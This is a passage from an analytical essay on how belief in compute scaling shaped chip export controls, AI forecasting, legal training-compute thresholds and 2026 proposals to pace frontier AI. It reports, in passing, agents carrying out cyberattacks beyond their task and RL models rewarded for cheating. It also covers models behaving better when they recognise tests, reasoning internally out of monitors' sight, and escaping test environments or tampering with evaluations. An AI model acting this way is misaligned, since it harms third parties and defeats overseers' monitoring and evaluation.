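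All of this concerns when somebody would have trained a model like GPT-3. It is harder to say when somebody would have set off the spending that followed, because that spending depended on a product the public wanted. Google had a capable chatbot before ChatGPT and didn't release it to the public, and OpenAI nearly shelved ChatGPT. But some of the spending had already begun. Internal Tech Emails' *OpenAI x Microsoft* reproduces an email from July 2022, four months before ChatGPT, in which Nadella complained that one of Microsoft's budgets would lose $4 billion the next year and added, "I want to spend this money". Microsoft was spending largely because of its deal with OpenAI, though, so this is weak evidence that the race would have happened without it.

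OpenAI probably brought large language models forward by about a year and the commercial race by somewhat more, though nobody has a good estimate of the second figure. A year or two is a large share of the time left to prepare if very powerful AI is five years away, but makes little difference if such AI is decades away.

### Chips as the thing to control

Governments that believe in scaling have a reason to restrict their rivals' access to compute. Methods leak easily, but chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. If compute decides who leads, a country can hold back a rival by refusing to sell it chips, even when the rival knows the methods. The United States first restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the restrictions a year later. The rules have changed several times since.

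Amodei, who led the GPT-3 project, has been among the strongest supporters of these controls. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, publicly rebuked him for calling for them. Both men have a commercial interest, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia would like to sell to them.

Chinese results since 2025 count against the simplest version of the policy's assumption. DeepSeek built R1, its answer to o1, on a base model trained with chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the 2022 rules. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that its benchmark results put it level with Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, was more reserved, finding it about as good at coding as the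 best public models of the first quarter of 2026, but he did not think distillation could explain its performance.

Ball estimated that Moonshot was three and a half to six and a half months behind the leaders. If effective compute grows 25-fold a year, the leaders had about 2.5 to 6 times as much as Moonshot, so either Moonshot had more than a tenth of their chips or its methods were better than theirs. The estimate covers only public models.

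This doesn't show that compute is unimportant. With efficiency improving about sixfold a year, a developer half a year behind needs only about 40% of the compute the leader used, provided it learns the better methods. Chip controls could therefore make it hard for a country to lead without doing much to stop it from following. So far Chinese developers have followed closely without taking the lead. That fits the idea that compute matters most for leading, though American companies' head start and larger budgets could also explain it.

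The controls may also limit how much a country can use AI once it has a good model. Because longer reasoning takes more compute per use, a developer with few chips can serve fewer customers and run fewer agents at once. Test scores and comparisons of release dates don't measure this limit. Moonshot partly avoids the problem by publishing K3's weights, which lets customers run the model on their own chips, including American ones.

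## How did belief in scaling shape safety planning?

Several plans, including restrictions on chip exports, focus on compute. If larger training runs bring new abilities, forecasters can predict when advanced AI will arrive by estimating when someone could afford a big enough run, and lawmakers can identify the riskiest models by the compute used to train them. Compute suits both purposes because developers choose how much to use before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until training is under way.

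### Dating advanced AI by its compute

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy, drafted a forecast of when AI would become transformative, meaning that its effect on the world would rival the Industrial Revolution's. Moravec had estimated the compute needed to run a mind. Cotra estimated the compute needed to train one, and when somebody could pay for it:

1. She estimated the FLOP needed to train a transformative system with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew this, so she used several comparisons, most of them with biology. The lowest was the computation a human brain may do by adulthood, about 10²⁴ FLOP. The highest was the computation that all animal nervous systems may have done over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹.
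2. She lowered the requirement each year to allow for better methods.
3. She estimated how much compute the biggest spender could buy each year, given cheaper chips and growing budgets.

In Cotra's model, transformative AI becomes possible in the year when a developer can buy the compute it requires. She divided her probability among the comparisons, giving most of it to intermediate ones that assumed a neural network about as large as the brain. This gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

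Some of Cotra's inputs look wrong, though nothing that has happened by December 2026 refutes her median of 2052. She assumed that better methods would halve the compute needed every two to three years, but Epoch AI later estimated a halving about every eight months for language models. Over six years, halving every two and a half years cuts the requirement about fivefold, while halving every eight months cuts it about 500-fold. In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, partly because AI able to automate AI research might be enough to transform the economy and might need less compute than she had supposed.

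GPT-4 used about 20 times as much compute as her lowest comparison and did not transform the economy, though she had given that comparison little weight. The bigger weakness was her assumption that better methods would reduce the compute needed slowly and steadily, which largely left out the possibility that AI would find such methods itself.

If compute explained nearly everything, a model's training compute should be the best guide to its test scores. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of forecasting AI agents' scores, some starting from compute and others from a model's release date. Apollo Research's summary of the study, which has the same title, presents forecasts that start from the release date. The team used the date to predict a model's rating in Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models'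 answers, and then used the rating to predict its test score. A release date reflects better methods as well as more compute, and it is public, while the leading developers keep their compute figures private.

### Thresholds in law

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it, about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. It can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold because of its abilities or its number of users. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission can fine developers from August 2026.

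American rules use a threshold ten times as high. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California kept the threshold in its Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. Developers of models above it must publish a report with each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, uses the same threshold and is due to take effect in January 2027.

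Both the European and Californian definitions count compute spent on fine-tuning and similar work as well as on pretraining, but they still miss a good deal. Many Claude models from 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and some of these advanced the state of the art, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article. If Kaplan counted compute as the Californian law does, most of Anthropic's models this year fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic would remain a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above that threshold.

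Each year, a fixed training-compute threshold exempts increasingly capable models. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer who needs 10²⁶ FLOP to reach some level of ability today will need only 10²⁵ in about 15 months. RL makes this worse because it can add a lot of ability for little extra training compute. Longer reasoning adds nothing to the count because it happens after training, when customers use the model. Lawmakers can lower the threshold, but it would then also cover many weak models from developers with inefficient methods.

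A threshold can still be useful as a first filter. It takes almost no effort to apply, developers know in advance whether it covers them, and the Commission can fill some of the gaps by adding smaller models. California's definition includes no such power, though a state agency must recommend updates each year.

### Effective compute as an alarm

The companies tried to account for better methods by measuring effective compute. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into safety levels and called for new tests of dangerous abilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even during a training run. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published similar rules. The table's last column shows how long each rise would take if effective compute grew 25-fold a year.

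| Early policy | Rise in effective compute that called for tests | Time between tests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | about 5 months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2 times | about 2.5 months |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | about 6.5 months |

Anthropic suggested measuring effective compute by something like loss on test text, so the trigger for testing depended on a scaling law. On GPT-3's curve, four times the compute lowers the loss by about 6%, so a 6% fall would require tests even if the developer had used no extra chips.

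An alarm based on loss would not have gone off when Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet came out, though their scores on Anthropic's internal index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140, according to IT之家. Yet in February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that somebody might use Claude 3.7 Sonnet to make biological weapons, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. He delayed the release for further tests, which took almost a week and found the model less capable than the staff had feared.

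Anthropic's policy had always required tests every three months, in addition to those triggered by increases in compute. From October 2024, it called for a full assessment after either a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. The February 2026 version dropped the compute threshold. Under that version, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and adds an assessment when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those already covered.

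Anthropic bases that judgement partly on its version of the Capabilities Index, which it began using in its policy evaluations with Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of unofficial notes. Other developers have also begun basing safety plans on abilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks in which companies name in advance the abilities that would pose intolerable risks without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training build and use biological weapons.

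### Would a pause store up progress?

Belief in scaling also gave people an argument against stopping. If governments banned large training runs for two years while factories kept making chips, developers would have a hardware overhang when the ban ended. They could then make one enormous jump without anyone having learned from the models in between.

The table shows the size of the largest training run as a multiple of the year 0 run. The figures are invented. Chip supply normally grows fourfold a year, and the ban covers years 1 and 2.

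| Year | No ban | Ban, chip supply grows as before | Ban, chip supply only doubles each year until it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 64 | 16 |

In his February 2023 statement "Planning for AGI and beyond", Altman argued that building advanced AI sooner would leave less compute unused, so progress would be more gradual and easier to adapt to.

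The simplest reply, also from the table, is that the ban never puts developers ahead of where they would otherwise have been. It gives people two more years, followed by a steeper rise. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what people do with the time. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a response to Altman's statement, describes a related objection from people who fear AI. Even if today's chatbots harm nobody, they "burn timeline" because they bring the dangerous systems closer.

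Another reply is that chip supply would not keep growing at the same rate, because factories build to meet demand. The overhang that fed the present boom came from the video game market. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that before ChatGPT, manufacturers were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for games, and could easily switch to AI chips. Computing capacity for AI has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022. AI companies now pay for much of that growth, so a ban would remove part of the reason for it, though customers would still want to run existing models.

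OpenAI's long stall in pretraining is a rough test of the overhang argument. If gw is right that unused chips and a backlog of research caused the steep fall in loss that followed, the stall supports the argument and suggests that unused methods pile up along with chips. A ban only on large runs would have the same effect, because researchers could keep finding improvements in small experiments. But OpenAI didn't choose its stall, and nobody used the time to prepare for what came next. A government that ended a ban could also limit how much larger the next run could be, which would spread the jump over several years.

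In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives a different reason for having opposed a pause in 2023. He thought the extra time would have been useless because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect. Studying their alignment, meaning whether they pursue the goals people intend, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He writes that today's models are "an almost endless gold mine" for such research, so even a year or two of delay could greatly reduce the risk.

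### OpenAI's proposal to limit loss

In that essay, published in September 2026, Amodei still opposed a halt but argued that developers must slow down. He gave two reasons: AI's growing ability to build its successors had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and a swarm of agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task in the incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He proposed first placing evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, then setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

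According to the blogger Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support, but President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins". On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which relies on the industry to regulate itself. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

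What a limit would measure was still unsettled. On 22 November Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Mint notes that he gave no value for the first limit and no date.

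Pachocki chose loss partly because ordinary tests become too easy as models improve. Most of the tests that challenged GPT-2 and GPT-3 no longer did so by the time of GPT-4, whereas OpenAI has measured loss on held-out text in much the same way for years. Loss also avoids a weakness of compute thresholds, which can miss a developer who reaches the same loss with fewer chips. For this reason, according to Mowshowitz, the METR employee Tenobrus thought loss was "directionally much better than just compute" for setting the pace, though he was unsure it was exactly the right measure.

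On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman backed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, but they wanted developers to prove that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. They called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and proposed using it alongside other evaluations. They wrote that passing the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor the models, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

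### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan replied on 4 December that loss would make a poor speed limit on its own. Based on the scores of o3 and GPT-4.5, a limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was more capable. 凤凰网 reports that a developer could also avoid the limit, with almost no drawback, by deliberately raising its loss without making its finished model weaker. For example, if the test text were code, a developer could leave some code out of pretraining and teach programming later.

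Kaplan's remaining objection is about safety. Developers who could not improve pretraining would do more RL, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. In RL, a faulty task can reward a model for cheating. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of RL environments and has evidence that defective ones contributed to some recent incidents. IT之家 also reports a pattern in Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better and the models run from smallest to largest.

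| Model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

If larger pretrained models behave better, a cap on pretraining could push developers towards worse-behaved ones. The evidence that larger models behave better is thin. It covers four models from one company, and Kaplan himself warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so the larger ones may behave better only during tests.

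The two sides agree on more than is apparent from the exchange. Pachocki had already listed most of the measurement problems, including that developers train and test on different data and that loss does not correspond directly to tasks people care about. He had also asked for limits based on other measurements, which answers much of the objection about RL.

According to IT之家, Kaplan accepts that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning internally, without writing it down where a monitor could read it. This is the best argument for Pachocki's choice, because if the limit is meant to stop models from outgrowing the monitors, the quality of pretraining may matter more than the finished model's test scores. Kaplan proposes making the monitors stronger as models grow, which he thinks would still catch specific misconduct such as escaping from a closed test environment or tampering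 with an evaluation.

He wants developers to track several things alongside loss:

- how capable a model is after all its training
- how well it can evade monitoring
- how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Capability tests cover what loss leaves out, but they are harder for companies to share. Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index relies mostly on its own private tests, so its scores are not directly comparable even with Epoch AI's public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, another page of the unofficial notes. A common limit would need common tests, which developers would have to replace as models mastered them. Neither company has proposed a number for such a limit.

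### Waiting periods and a delayed training run

Amodei, who wrote "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", preferred to limit what developers do with a new model rather than cap compute. On 30 November, the day of OpenAI's statement, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law for the leading developers. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days in which a developer could not use a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. A regulator could extend the wait. The law would also block developers from training or releasing models that passed certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety.

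Anthropic took two steps on its own. It delayed pretraining, as it had already disclosed to investors, and Amodei now put the delay at six weeks or more, from November to January. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called this "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic also adopted its own waiting period, but set it at 14 days. The company says the pretraining delay helped it move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

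Critics found this far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that once AI can fully improve itself, it might need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. A 14-day delay for each generation would total 84 days, and even Amodei's proposed law would add only 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

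Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides which work counts as safety research, and therefore what the 14-day rule forbids. Mowshowitz doubts that rules will constrain a determined company. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he points out that Anthropic already wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept another as its own policy. He also finds no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build advanced AI safely, or how the company would notice if it couldn't.

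Amodei concedes some of this. He writes that leading the field lets Anthropic set an example but also speeds up its rivals. He doesn't think anyone should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, and says one company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. When he called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) noted that people would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to protect its own position.

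### What would slowing down cost?

Another plan, proposed by Westover and Sheffield (2026) in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would limit all the compute that a company spends on making AI more capable, including experiments. Better methods would get around this limit less easily than a threshold for a single run, because researchers need compute to find and confirm them. The hard part is deciding which work counts. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let companies relabel capabilities research as something else, and they ignore work that uses little compute. If researchers can largely replace experiments with careful thought, the limit would miss that work.

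Opponents of a slowdown usually answer that China would take the lead. ChinaTalk argues that limiting compute would set American developers back less than people expect, because each step up in ability requires multiplying the compute used. If effective compute grows 25-fold a year, a company that gives up half its chips loses only about 2.6 months of progress. Giving up nine-tenths would set it back about 8.6 months, more than the six to seven months by which ChinaTalk thinks Chinese developers trail. The calculation assumes that the company keeps finding better methods at the same rate with fewer chips for experiments. If it finds them more slowly, the delay grows for as long as the limit lasts, although Chinese developers would then also have fewer American advances to copy.
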